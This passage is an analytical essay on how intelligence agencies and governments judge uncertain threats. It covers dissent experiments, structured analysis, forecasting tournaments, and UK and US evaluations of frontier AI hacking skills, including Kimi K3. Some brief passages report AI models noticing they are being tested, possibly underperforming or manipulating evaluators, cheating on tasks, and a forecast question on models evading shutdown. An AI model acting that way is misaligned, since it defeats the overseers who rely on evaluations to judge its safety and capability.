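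Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential effects of dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy and consensus approaches*, tested middle managers instead of students. The managers worked on strategic planning, and structured argument again did better than consensus. The bigger difference between the laboratory and a government is that participants in an experiment risk nothing by disagreeing. They have no minister waiting for a particular answer, and they will probably never have to work with the devil's advocate again.

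These experiments also measure how good a recommendation seems to judges rather than how accurate it is, because a business case has no known answer to check against. A group that has had to answer objections may write a more thorough paper without being right more often.

De Dreu and Weingart add that the benefits of disagreement disappear quickly when conflict becomes intense. This may partly explain why Team B's panel on Soviet objectives, whose members clashed with the CIA's analysts, achieved less than the calmer technical panels.

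### Assigned and sincere dissent

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested whether a dissenter's sincerity matters. In an experiment that Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018) describes, each participant discussed how much compensation someone should receive. The researchers had written all the arguments that seemed to come from the other participants. Two of the others agreed with her that the compensation should be low. In some versions a third, person B, argued for a high figure, either because he apparently believed in it or because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were identical in both cases.

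Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced the devil's advocate mainly thought of more support for what they already believed, while sincere dissent made people think more broadly.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three devil's advocates by counting and rating the solutions that people proposed. The group knew that one advocate privately agreed with the case he had to argue and that another disagreed with it, but did not know what the third thought. The sincere dissenter produced better results than all three. Even a devil's advocate who believed his own case was less effective when people knew he had been assigned to make it. The head of Israel's devil's advocate unit had this problem in September 2023.

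Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey also found in 2002 that real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to make groups look for opposing information. Groups of three tend to look for information that supports the option they already favour. The experiment involved 201 employees and managers from businesses and public organisations. In some groups all the members favoured the same option, while in others they were split, and some groups also used a devil's advocate.

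A government that wants dissent should therefore look for people who already disagree before it assigns someone to argue a view they don't hold. The dissenters also need to disagree with one another. The members of Team B's objectives panel sincerely disagreed with the CIA, but they largely shared one view of the Soviet Union, so they had little reason to look for evidence against it.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

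Instead of adding a dissenter, an agency can ask each analyst to test several explanations. Analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA, is one of the best-known procedures for doing this. It has eight steps:

1. List all the possible explanations.
2. List the important evidence.
3. Make a table with a column for each explanation and a row for each piece of evidence. Rate how well they fit, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent).
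4. Remove evidence that fits every explanation about equally well.
5. Add up only the negative ratings. The explanation with the fewest negative points is the most likely.
6. Check whether the result would change if a few critical items meant something else.
7. Report the conclusion and how likely the other explanations are.
8. List future events that would support or weaken the conclusion.

Iraq's aluminium tubes make a convenient example. The facts in this table come from that case, but the ratings are only illustrative:

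| Evidence | Centrifuges | Rockets |
|---|---|---|
| The tubes are made of a very strong alloy | +2 | +2 |
| The tolerances are tight | +1 | −1 |
| Iraq wants enough tubes for at least 100,000 centrifuges | −1 | +1 |
| Iraq says the tubes are for rockets | 0 | +2 |
| The dimensions exactly match an existing Iraqi rocket | −2 | +2 |
| **Total of negative ratings** | **−3** | **−1** |

Rockets are the better explanation. Step 4 removes the alloy from the evidence because it fits both uses, which helps an analyst who has thought only about centrifuges. Iraq's statement scores zero under the centrifuge hypothesis because a government hiding a nuclear programme would probably say the same thing.

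Without the last row, however, each explanation has one negative point and the method gives no answer. The Army's rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Iraqi rocket, so the table would have helped only if filling it in had prompted someone to look them up.

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, criticise the rule in step 5. In their example, one explanation has ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and another has 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. The second wins, although almost nothing supports it. Counting only negative evidence suits few intelligence questions, because a single contrary report rarely rules out, for example, that a country is building a weapon. It makes sense for a universal claim such as "all swans are white", which one black swan disproves. The method also doesn't clearly define "consistent" or account for how likely each explanation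 was before the evidence arrived.

### A test on British analysts

Mandel and colleagues tested the method on 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months in the job. Half received half a day's training and then used the method. The other half worked however they liked and had the training afterwards.

The analysts had to judge which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and had 12 clues, such as his languages and whether he was under 40. They also knew how common each characteristic was in each tribe. If the clues are independent of one another, the man has a 46% chance of being from the Conda tribe, 31% from the Dengo, 15% from the Bango and 8% from the Acanda.

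The Acanda make up only 5% of the population and the Conda 30%. An analyst who ignored these shares but calculated everything else correctly would have given the Acanda a 36% probability and the Conda 33%, and so would have chosen the least likely tribe.

In *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (2019), Dhami, Belton and Mandel later studied the written work of the same 50 analysts. The two papers report on one experiment, so they do not independently confirm each other.

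| Result | With the method | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in each probability | 26 points | 21 points |
| Average total of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Considered how well clues distinguished the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |

The method made analysts much better at recognising which clues were useful, but this did not make their answers more accurate. The difference in average error was not statistically significant. With so few analysts, the method's effect could have been anywhere from 11 points worse to 2 points better, which makes a substantial benefit on this task unlikely.

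Both groups also gave probabilities that added up to far more than 100%. This often happens when people judge several possibilities one at a time, because each looks plausible when they concentrate on it. A minister who asks separately about four explanations for an event may hear that three of them are likely.

Just five of the 25 trained analysts followed the rule to count only negative evidence. Most of the others also counted the positive evidence, which was probably wiser. The experiment is therefore a good test of what analysts do after a short course, but not of the method as Heuer designed it.

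Dhami and colleagues argue that the method is even less likely to help with real intelligence, where the evidence is incomplete and sometimes deliberately misleading. This is plausible for the scoring part of the method. But the task listed all four explanations for the analysts, and the method might be most useful when people would otherwise overlook one. American agencies never seriously considered that Saddam Hussein had destroyed his weapons and was bluffing. An experiment that gives everyone the full list cannot show whether the method would have led the agencies to consider that possibility.

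Simple arithmetic worked better than the training. Mandel and colleagues first adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100%. For example, 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% became 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. This cut the average error from 23 points to 15, and averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts cut it to 9. Most of the benefit of averaging came from combining the answers of two or three people.

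These improvements are smaller than they look. Someone who knew nothing and gave each tribe 25% would have had an average error of 13.5 points, which is lower than the typical analyst's error even after the first correction. Averaging random answers reduced their error by a similar amount, because it pulled them towards 25%. But averaging more analysts' answers also put the tribes in a more accurate order, which did not happen with random answers. This means the analysts had some knowledge that was hard to see in any one person's answers.

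### How much do agencies know about their own methods?

American agencies greatly expanded their use of such procedures, known as structured analytic techniques, after the Iraq failure. Artner, Girven and Bruce (2016) interviewed managers and analysts for a review by the research organisation RAND, *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*. They found that none of the interviewees' agencies routinely measured whether the techniques improved analysis.

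The reviewers examined a small sample of finished papers:

| Papers | Number examined | Used a structured technique |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 29 | 6 |
| National Intelligence Council | 14 | 4 |
| Defense Intelligence Agency and CIA, on four selected issues | 20 | 8 |

The papers that used a technique covered a wider range of outcomes, while the others mostly assumed that current trends would continue. But the most common technique was writing alternative scenarios, and a paper with several scenarios is bound to cover more outcomes. The reviewers did not check which papers proved accurate, and they warned against applying their results to intelligence products in general.

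One of the CIA papers used a Team A/Team B exercise to examine a country's political future. Artner and colleagues could not tell from the paper whether the two teams really disagreed or were playing assigned parts. Nemeth's experiments suggest that readers need to know which it was.

The reviewers found only a few earlier experiments, with mixed results. In 2000 a study at American military intelligence centres reported that structured hypothesis testing made analysts much more accurate in one trial and had little effect in another. A 2004 experiment found that analysis of competing hypotheses reduced bias towards a first idea only among people with no intelligence background. Dhami and colleagues say this was partly because the experienced participants showed less bias to begin with.

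### The Good Judgment Project

Much better evidence comes from the 2011–2015 forecasting tournament that Friedman, Baker and colleagues drew on to study vague wording. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (Mellers and colleagues, 2015) explains that a US intelligence research agency started the tournament after a National Academy of Sciences report called for systematic tracking of analysts' accuracy. University groups competed to give the most accurate probabilities for world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, did best, and tested ways of improving forecasts with its thousands of volunteers.

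Chang and colleagues, in *Developing expert political judgment* (2016), report that a course of less than an hour in probability and common mistakes of judgement improved Brier scores by 6–11% compared with untrained volunteers. That would turn a score of 0.20 into one between about 0.18 and 0.19. The gain was modest but consistent over four years. Practice and cognitive ability also helped, largely independently of the training.

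The project also found that volunteers who shared information in teams were more accurate than those who worked alone. The superforecasters worked in their own teams and were more accurate still. Their success is partly due to selection, so an agency should not expect the same improvement from putting its existing staff into teams.

The project then combined the forecasts statistically, giving more weight to people with good records and often moving the average closer to 0% or 100%. One way to do this is to square the odds, which turns a 70% forecast (7 to 3) into one of about 84% (49 to 9). This is reasonable if the forecasters know different things, since each would be more confident if they knew what the others know. But it makes the combined forecast overconfident if they have all read the same report.

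In *Improving Intelligence Analysis with Decision Science* (2015), Dhami, Mandel and colleagues recommended that intelligence agencies use training, selection, better team structures and statistical correction. It is less clear how much the agencies would gain. Stastny and Lehner found that American intelligence reports forecast poorly, and that a prediction market in which intelligence staff traded on future events was more accurate. Mandel (2019) advised some scepticism about the market result. One reason for caution is that the market gave exact probabilities, while readers had to infer them from the wording of the reports.

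Tournament questions are also easier than many official ones. They are settled within months, so forecasters soon learn how well they did. An analyst who judges whether another state has a secret laboratory may never learn whether the judgement was right.

### Why independence matters

Averaging works because people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. Suppose that two estimates are equally good and neither is biased. Write σ² for the error variance of each one, which is its average squared error, and ρ for the correlation between their errors. The average of the two has an error variance of:

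σ² × (1 + ρ) / 2

If the errors are unrelated, ρ is 0 and the average has half the error variance of a single estimate. If the errors correlate at 0.8, it still has 90%, so the second estimate has added very little. More estimates hardly help in that case:

| Correlation between errors | Error variance with two estimates | With ten estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 0.4 | 70% | 46% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 82% |

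If the errors of equally accurate estimates have a correlation of 0.8, averaging any number of them leaves at least 80% of the error variance of a single estimate. Averaging two independent estimates leaves 50%, so two independent teams are better than a hundred teams that make nearly the same mistakes.

A second team can be much less accurate than the first and still be more useful than an equally accurate team whose errors are correlated with the first team's. If the second team's error variance is two and a half times the first's but their errors are uncorrelated, a simple average of the two estimates has 87.5% of the first team's error variance. The figure is 90% if the two teams are equally accurate but their errors have a correlation of 0.8. A government can therefore gain from outsiders who know less than its own specialists if they use different evidence or methods.

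Teams also look more convincing when their errors are correlated, because their estimates are closer together. If each team is typically wrong by 10 percentage points, two teams with independent errors will typically differ by about 14 points, and two whose errors correlate at 0.8 by only about 6. Much of that agreement comes from shared mistakes, though a minister might find it reassuring.

Averaging two teams' estimates does not remove the bias if both are biased in the same direction. Two teams that trusted Curveball would both have been wrong about Iraq's mobile plants. It is safer for the teams to write down their estimates before they talk to each other, and then share the evidence behind any large difference.

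### An argument about AI risk

Sharing evidence does not always lead people to agree. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. The institute recruited 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100. The worried participants were experts in the field, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters.

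The participants spent many hours exchanging arguments and looking for questions whose answers would be known by 2030. For each question, they estimated how likely a "yes" was and how each answer would change their view of the risk. For example, someone who puts the risk at 10% might see a 20% chance of a "yes", which would raise her estimate to 28%, while a "no" would lower it to 5.5%. That question is useful to her, but not to someone whose estimate would stay at 10% either way.

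The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, published in March 2024, reports that neither side moved much towards the other. The worried group finished with a median estimate of 20% and the sceptics with 0.12%. One of the best questions for narrowing the disagreement was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that an AI model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the roughly 20-point gap by only about one point.

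The two sides seemed to disagree less about the next few years than about what would happen later and how the world changes more broadly. The sceptics expected slower change and wanted stronger evidence for an unprecedented event. The two sides were closer over a longer period. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that some sceptics saw a real chance of an AI catastrophe within 1,000 years.

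The exercise had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it shows little about what experts in general believe. It also took place when AI models were much weaker. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) is a later journal version of the same exercise, not a new test.

Other adversarial collaborations have had more success. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a 2025 survey of scholars who had worked with their opponents, about 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. These are the scholars' own accounts, and people who agree to work with an opponent are probably more open-minded than most.

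The AI exercise also shows that combining two very different estimates can be difficult. The simple average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%. Averaging their odds instead, by multiplying them and taking the square root, gives about 1.7%. Both methods are respectable, but if a precaution is worth taking only above 5%, they lead to opposite decisions. A decision-maker needs to examine the reasons behind the two estimates before choosing a formula.

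### From experiments to government

Experiments have established that brief training and averaging make forecasts more accurate on short-term questions with clear answers. Making probabilities add up to 100% also helps, although the British test involved only one artificial problem. Sincere disagreement makes groups search more widely for information. There is fairly good evidence that devil's advocacy leads to better decisions than unchallenged advice does, but much less that it makes intelligence judgements more accurate.

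Governments that set up competing assessments usually also want leaders to make better decisions about rare and dangerous events. None of these experiments compared what real decision-makers decided when given one official assessment with what they decided when given two. So it is an assumption that ministers would use the second assessment to correct the first instead of choosing the one they preferred.

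An agency could cheaply test whether second opinions improve its forecasts. It could pick half of its routine forecasting questions at random, give them to a second team that had not seen the first team's answers, and score the results a year later. The test would show whether the second team improved accuracy and how closely the two teams' errors correlated. Wars are too rare to test this way, but an agency that finds an error correlation of 0.8 on routine questions has little reason to expect independent errors on the question of whether to start a war.

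## How firm are governments' estimates of what frontier AI can do?

Officials who judge what a new AI model can do can usually get hold of the model and test it, which gives them a large advantage over analysts who judge another country's weapons. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tracked models' hacking skills since 2023. Its American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which took the name CAISSI in autumn 2026. Both run capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, usually on a fixed set of tasks.

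These tests produce scores with error margins, which the 2002 Iraq estimate did not have. But a government wants to know, for example, whether criminals could use the model to shut down a hospital, and officials can only answer that through a series of inferences from the score.

### From a test to a judgement

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced a model, Kimi K3, and promised to publish its weights, the numbers that let anyone run a model on their own machines. A week later UK AISI and CAISI judged that K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself, if someone told it to and gave it network access. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains how they reached that judgment.

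The evaluators started by choosing tasks. In one, "The Last Ones", the model has to break through a simulated company network of about 20 machines in 32 steps. In another, ExploitBench, it has to build attacks from 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Anyone who generalizes from such tasks assumes that a model that can do them can do similar things elsewhere.

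The next step is elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's best performance. A low score may mean that the model lacks the skill or that the testers didn't try hard enough. The institutes let K3 process up to 100 million tokens (short chunks of text) in each attempt. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, scored 5–10% lower on mathematics without a prompt supplied by its developer.

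The testers then have to turn the results into a score. K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. Neither figure shows how likely a criminal would be to succeed by trying repeatedly, so K3 can sound half competent by the first and unreliable by the second. With a 10% chance per attempt, ten attempts would give about a 65% chance of at least one success, provided that nobody noticed the failures.

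Comparing the score with human performance helps ministers understand it. The institutes say that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the 32 steps. That figure is an estimate, and a model that finishes the course is not necessarily as capable as the expert, who could also deal with an alarm or a suspicious administrator.

The last inference is that results in the simulation carry over to real networks. "The Last Ones" has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers built in a route that works. The two institutes listed these differences and carefully limited their conclusion to weakly defended systems. An official who shortened that conclusion to "K3 can hack companies" would omit most of these qualifications.

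### Ten attempts are very few

UK AISI also ran the simulated attack with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that its developer, Anthropic, at first shared only with selected partners because of its hacking ability. The model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version did so in 6 of 10. These are too few attempts to establish that the later version is better. The exact 95% intervals for the success rates are about 7–65% for the earlier version and 26–88% for the later one. If the two versions were equally good, a difference at least this large would turn up more than a third of the time.

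The same ten attempts can support other comparisons. The best model in the joint assessment completed the attack in 7 of 10 attempts, while K3 completed it once. If the two models were equally good, a difference this large would appear only about 2% of the time. The gap is clearer in the ExploitBench results, where the leading American models achieved the most serious kind of attack, running arbitrary code on the target, in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, and K3 achieved it in none.

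More attempts would help, and they are cheap. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, UK AISI would need about 40 attempts with each version to have a good chance of telling them apart. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a full-length attempt with two older Claude models at about $85, so 40 attempts would cost about $3,400. The newest models cost more, but a government could still easily afford the attempts. Extra attempts on one network would still show nothing about how the model would do on a different one.

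Stated margins of error can also leave out variation in how testers set up a test. In early July, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9 points. Two weeks later, UK AISI and CAISI scored the same model at 24%. Chance would rarely produce a difference that large with such a small standard error, so a change in the set-up is the more likely cause.

Sometimes the result depends mainly on a definition. METR, a non-profit research group, estimates how long a task can be, measured by the time it takes a human, for a model to have a 50% chance of completing it. Its June 2026 figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol range from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how the analysts treat attempts in which the model cheated. More attempts would not narrow this range, because someone would still have to decide whether a model that gets the right result by breaking the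 rules has shown the ability.

Trials with people are the best check on whether test results hold in the real world, but they are slow and small. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology. They estimated that it made success 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI help could therefore have reduced the novices' chances by about a quarter or multiplied them by more than two and a half. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it leaves even more doubt about current ones. A minister who was accurately told that the trial found "no significant effect" would be badly misled if they took that to mean "no effect".

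### Bad questions, and models that notice the test

CAISI's suite includes SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real programming problems that OpenAI developed. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% had checks that rejected correct answers, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Faulty checks lower scores and leaked problems raise them, so a score alone doesn't show which error is larger.

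Secret tests reduce the risk of leaks. CAISI wrote its own programming benchmark, PortBench, and keeps it private. On the public SWE-bench Verified, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%, but on PortBench they scored 44% and 78%. The gap is much bigger on PortBench, which nobody could practise for, as one would expect if developers had tuned their models to the public test. The two tests also demand different skills, which may explain part of the change.

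A model may also behave differently if something in the task reveals that it is a test. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during safety tests that it thought it was being tested. Testers will overestimate such a model's safety if it refuses dangerous requests more often in tests than in use, and underestimate its capability if it performs below its ability. Conventional error margins cover neither error, because both can recur each time the test is repeated. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wants government reviews to look for models that manipulate their evaluators (*Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*).

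### How far behind are Chinese models?

No estimate of AI capability has mattered more to American policy than the estimate of the gap between American and Chinese models, and public statements about it differ widely. In June 2026 President Trump said "we're beating China by a lot" (Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). The same week Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, said China was "months, if not now weeks" from matching American frontier models (CyberScoop's *Intel agencies*).

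People who measure the gap disagree less than this. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. Two months later it found GLM-5.2 similar overall to an OpenAI model six months older, and similar in hacking to an American model only four months older. UK AISI, which looked only at hacking, found a gap of four to seven months for models with public weights. The research organisation Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026) got several different estimates for Kimi K3 alone.

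| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall ability | about 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall ability | about 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | about 4 months |
| UK AISI | Models with public weights, hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023, overall ability | 7 months on average |
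| Epoch AI | Public and private weights since January 2026, overall ability | 4 months on average |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, index weighted towards everyday tasks | 1–3 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, overall ability | 4–6 months |
| scaling01 | Time for China to match Mythos Preview after its release | about 9–11 months |
| CSIS | Time for China to develop similar hacking models | none, or slightly under a year |

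Most of these figures are compatible, because they answer different questions.

#### What CAISI's eight months means

CAISI treats models like pupils who sit the same exam. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is:

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

In CAISI's method, a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving five subjects equal weight, and then finds when American models reached DeepSeek V4 Pro's level. On its scale, a 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high.

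The 95% margin on DeepSeek's score was 28 points either way. If American models gained the 460 points in about eight months, 28 points correspond to half a month. The choice of tests adds much more uncertainty than chance in the results. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek selected, its model looked about as good as American models only two months older. CAISI deserves more trust here, even though it belongs to one of the two competing governments, because it committed to its tests beforehand and some of them were secret.

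Some indexes are less precise. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its overall index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. The 90% intervals for several leading models span about three to five points, or roughly two and a half to four months of progress. It may therefore be hard to distinguish a four-month gap from a seven-month gap for a single model, though an average over several models is more precise.

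#### Percentages and months

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the best American and Chinese models only 2.7% apart, which Caixin Global (2026) reported as near parity. A small gap in scores doesn't necessarily mean a short gap in time. On one of CAISI's mathematics tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96% and GPT-5.5 scored 99%, so their odds of a correct answer were 24 to 1 and 99 to 1. When both models are close to full marks, a test can barely measure how much better one is.

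#### Hacking and general ability

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world in general ability soon after its announcement, which scaling01 calculates put it one to three months behind the leading models. It was much further from the top on hacking, where it reached step 17 of the simulated attack while the leading American models averaged 28.5.

One possible reason is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of doing this with one of Anthropic's models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* suggests that such answers would contain little advanced hacking because Anthropic blocks requests for it. This explanation fits the results but doesn't prove the accusation, since Moonshot may have worked harder on other skills.

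The institutes also switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure the most those models could do. This allows the right comparison for judging which country is ahead, but a hospital worried about criminals needs to compare an American model with its safeguards on to a Chinese model whose safeguards did not interfere with the tests.

#### Looking back and looking forward

Most figures for the gap between American and Chinese models give the time since American models were as good as Chinese ones are now. Defenders usually want to know how long it will be before the best current American abilities are available to everyone. These two gaps are equal if both countries improve at the same steady rate, but they differ when the leader jumps ahead.

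For example, a follower might be four points behind a leader while both gain one point a month. If the leader then releases a model that is six points better, the follower is still as good as the leader was four months ago, but it now needs ten months to reach the leader's new level.

In April 2026, UK AISI saw some of its largest ever jumps in hacking ability from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The institute warned that its estimate of how far open-weight models trail, four to seven months, doesn't predict whether they will repeat those jumps. Scaling01 puts K3 four to six months behind on overall ability, but expects Chinese models to match Mythos Preview about nine to eleven months after its release. CSIS's "slightly less than a year" is also a forecast, which helps explain why it is longer. A bank that needs six months to replace its old software would be wrong to conclude that it is too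 late because past models trailed by four months.

#### Models that nobody outside has tested

All these measurements leave out models that developers have not released. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told Axios that China may well have very good private models. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that the true gap between American and Chinese models could be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest. It could be larger because American companies also have unreleased models. Anthropic's staff, for instance, had access to Mythos Preview for about six weeks before the company announced it.

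Only intelligence could reduce this doubt, and the agencies have published little about it. According to The Cipher Brief, their annual threat assessment of March 2026 called China "the most capable competitor" in AI and judged that it aims to displace the United States as the leader by 2030. Neither judgment indicates how many months separate the two countries, so the assessment is compatible with every row of the table. Officials told Axios in June that China and Japan had narrowed the gap faster than the agencies anticipated. Nobody can measure the agencies' error unless they recorded how fast they expected the gap to narrow.

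#### Does the gap matter?

Daniel Remler, a former State Department adviser now at the Center for a New American Security, thinks officials should worry less about the gap between American and Chinese models and more about what Chinese models can do. In *Red Lines*, Remler (2026) argues that relative rankings make governments complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks. He adds that a Chinese model that can run a hacking campaign is dangerous whether or not an American one is better.

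He is right about defence. The most useful finding about K3 for a small company was that it once completed a simulated attack on a poorly defended network, and that would matter just as much if American models were two years ahead. But officials need to know the size of the gap for other decisions. For example, a government has to estimate when others will have a similar model to know how much time it gains by keeping its own private.

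Remler also complained in June that the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, weeks or months late. He wanted them within 72 hours of a model's release. CAISI took 22 days to assess GLM-5.2 and, with its British partner, seven days to assess Kimi K3. Faster assessments can be less reliable. The K3 assessment based its overall hacking score on a single benchmark and had a wider margin of error than usual. But a slow assessment can be out of date when it appears. In its November 2025 evaluation, CAISI called another Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, the most capable from China, but DeepSeek's model had overtaken it by the following spring.

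### "Not years, it is months"

On 22 June 2026 the heads of the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning to business leaders. They wrote that frontier models "are anticipated to exceed current industry expectations" and would transform both attack and defence, and added, "The timeline is not years, it is months." Their three-page warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), cites no evidence for the timeline and gives no probability or level of confidence.

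The Five Eyes agencies don't make clear what will happen within months. The sentence before that claim is about models exceeding expectations, but it doesn't specify whose models or which abilities. Later the agencies wrote that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date in months, which is a much milder claim and almost certainly true. ASD's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026), the Australian agency's own summary, uses the milder claim.

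Journalists interpreted the agencies' estimate more strongly. CyberScoop took the agencies to mean that advanced hacking abilities would become broadly available to the public within the year. The Decoder's *Five Eyes intelligence alliance says frontier AI models could reshape offensive cyber*, citing the Guardian, reported that models "capable of taking down governments and businesses" were only months away. The agencies had not mentioned taking down governments. A reader who saw only the headline would have come away with a far more frightening estimate than the one the agencies signed, much as readers in 2007 read the opening clause of the Iran estimate but not its footnote.

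Outside experts objected from both sides. Some who had examined the models argued that they were not an entirely new kind of threat, according to The Cipher Brief. CyberScoop observed that the agencies' advice had changed little in decades: install updates quickly, retire old systems, and limit who has access. John Strand, who runs a security company and spent 15 years in the Five Eyes intelligence community, thought people were underestimating the danger. He told ClearanceJobs that "we are horribly behind" in understanding how fast AI can carry out a whole attack.

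The journalist Tom Uren thought the agencies were right. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) describes a hacker in Addis Ababa who used two American models to break into at least 14 companies. Uren argued that by June the hacker could have done the same with a free model on his own machine, but that attackers could not just ask such a model to run a fully automated campaign. The K3 result a month later brought fully automated campaigns somewhat closer, though on a network without defenders.

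There was reasonable public evidence for a timeline of months. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that UK AISI's Andrew Strait had said on 4 June that open models might be only five to seven months behind the leaders. The agencies may have had better evidence that they could not publish. They were more vague than overconfident. "Months" can mean three or eighteen, and because they didn't define the event they were predicting, their prediction could never turn out to be false.

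They could have written, for illustration, that a freely downloadable model would probably (55–80%) match Mythos Preview's hacking skills by mid-2027, and that they had moderate confidence in this because the tests were few and private Chinese models were unknown. A bank could have used such an estimate for planning, and others could have checked it.

The missing probability matters little for most of the advice, because companies should install updates quickly anyway, but it would matter a great deal if a government cited the same sentence to justify closing a public service until engineers had replaced its computers.

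The Five Eyes countries' cyber agencies had issued joint public warnings before this one, including one in 2023 about Chinese hackers in American infrastructure. A former intelligence officer nevertheless wrote in The Cipher Brief that he could not recall another, and that the warning's unanimity was itself a message. The agencies say they share threat information closely, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent opinions would be.

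### Errors in both directions

Governments' estimates of AI have sometimes been too high and sometimes too low, so governments can't correct them by always adjusting in the same direction.

People have often underestimated how fast models improve. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded in 2026, from recent benchmark results, that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. UK AISI made a similar error when it estimated in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months, a figure it later shortened. Task length grows less than threefold in a year if it doubles every eight months, but eightfold if it doubles every four, so an error of this size soon makes a forecast useless. UK AISI also thinks its tests probably understated what models with public weights can do, because it made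 no special effort to improve their performance.

Other errors make AI models look more capable, or closer to the frontier, than they are. DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks made it look about six months closer to the frontier. Simulated networks without defenders overstate the ability of every model that attacks them. Garbarino's estimate of "weeks" was roughly right for K3's place in some general rankings, but not for hacking. A month later, the institutes found that K3 was far behind in that area.

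Developers know the benchmarks and work to raise their scores on them, so scores can rise faster than usefulness or danger. The experts' low forecasts of benchmark scores therefore don't show that they underestimated what AI will do outside the tests. Someone who doubles every forecast of danger because the benchmark forecasts were too low may end up overestimating the danger.

AI estimates can be checked quickly, unlike the nuclear estimates. For instance, UK AISI could publish the probability that a freely downloadable model will complete "The Last Ones" in at least five of ten attempts by the end of June 2027, and anyone could score the forecast that summer. If the institute made 20 or 30 such forecasts a year, ministers would soon have a record of how often their advisers are right, which they have never had for most contested technical questions.

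## What happened when the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 in June 2026?

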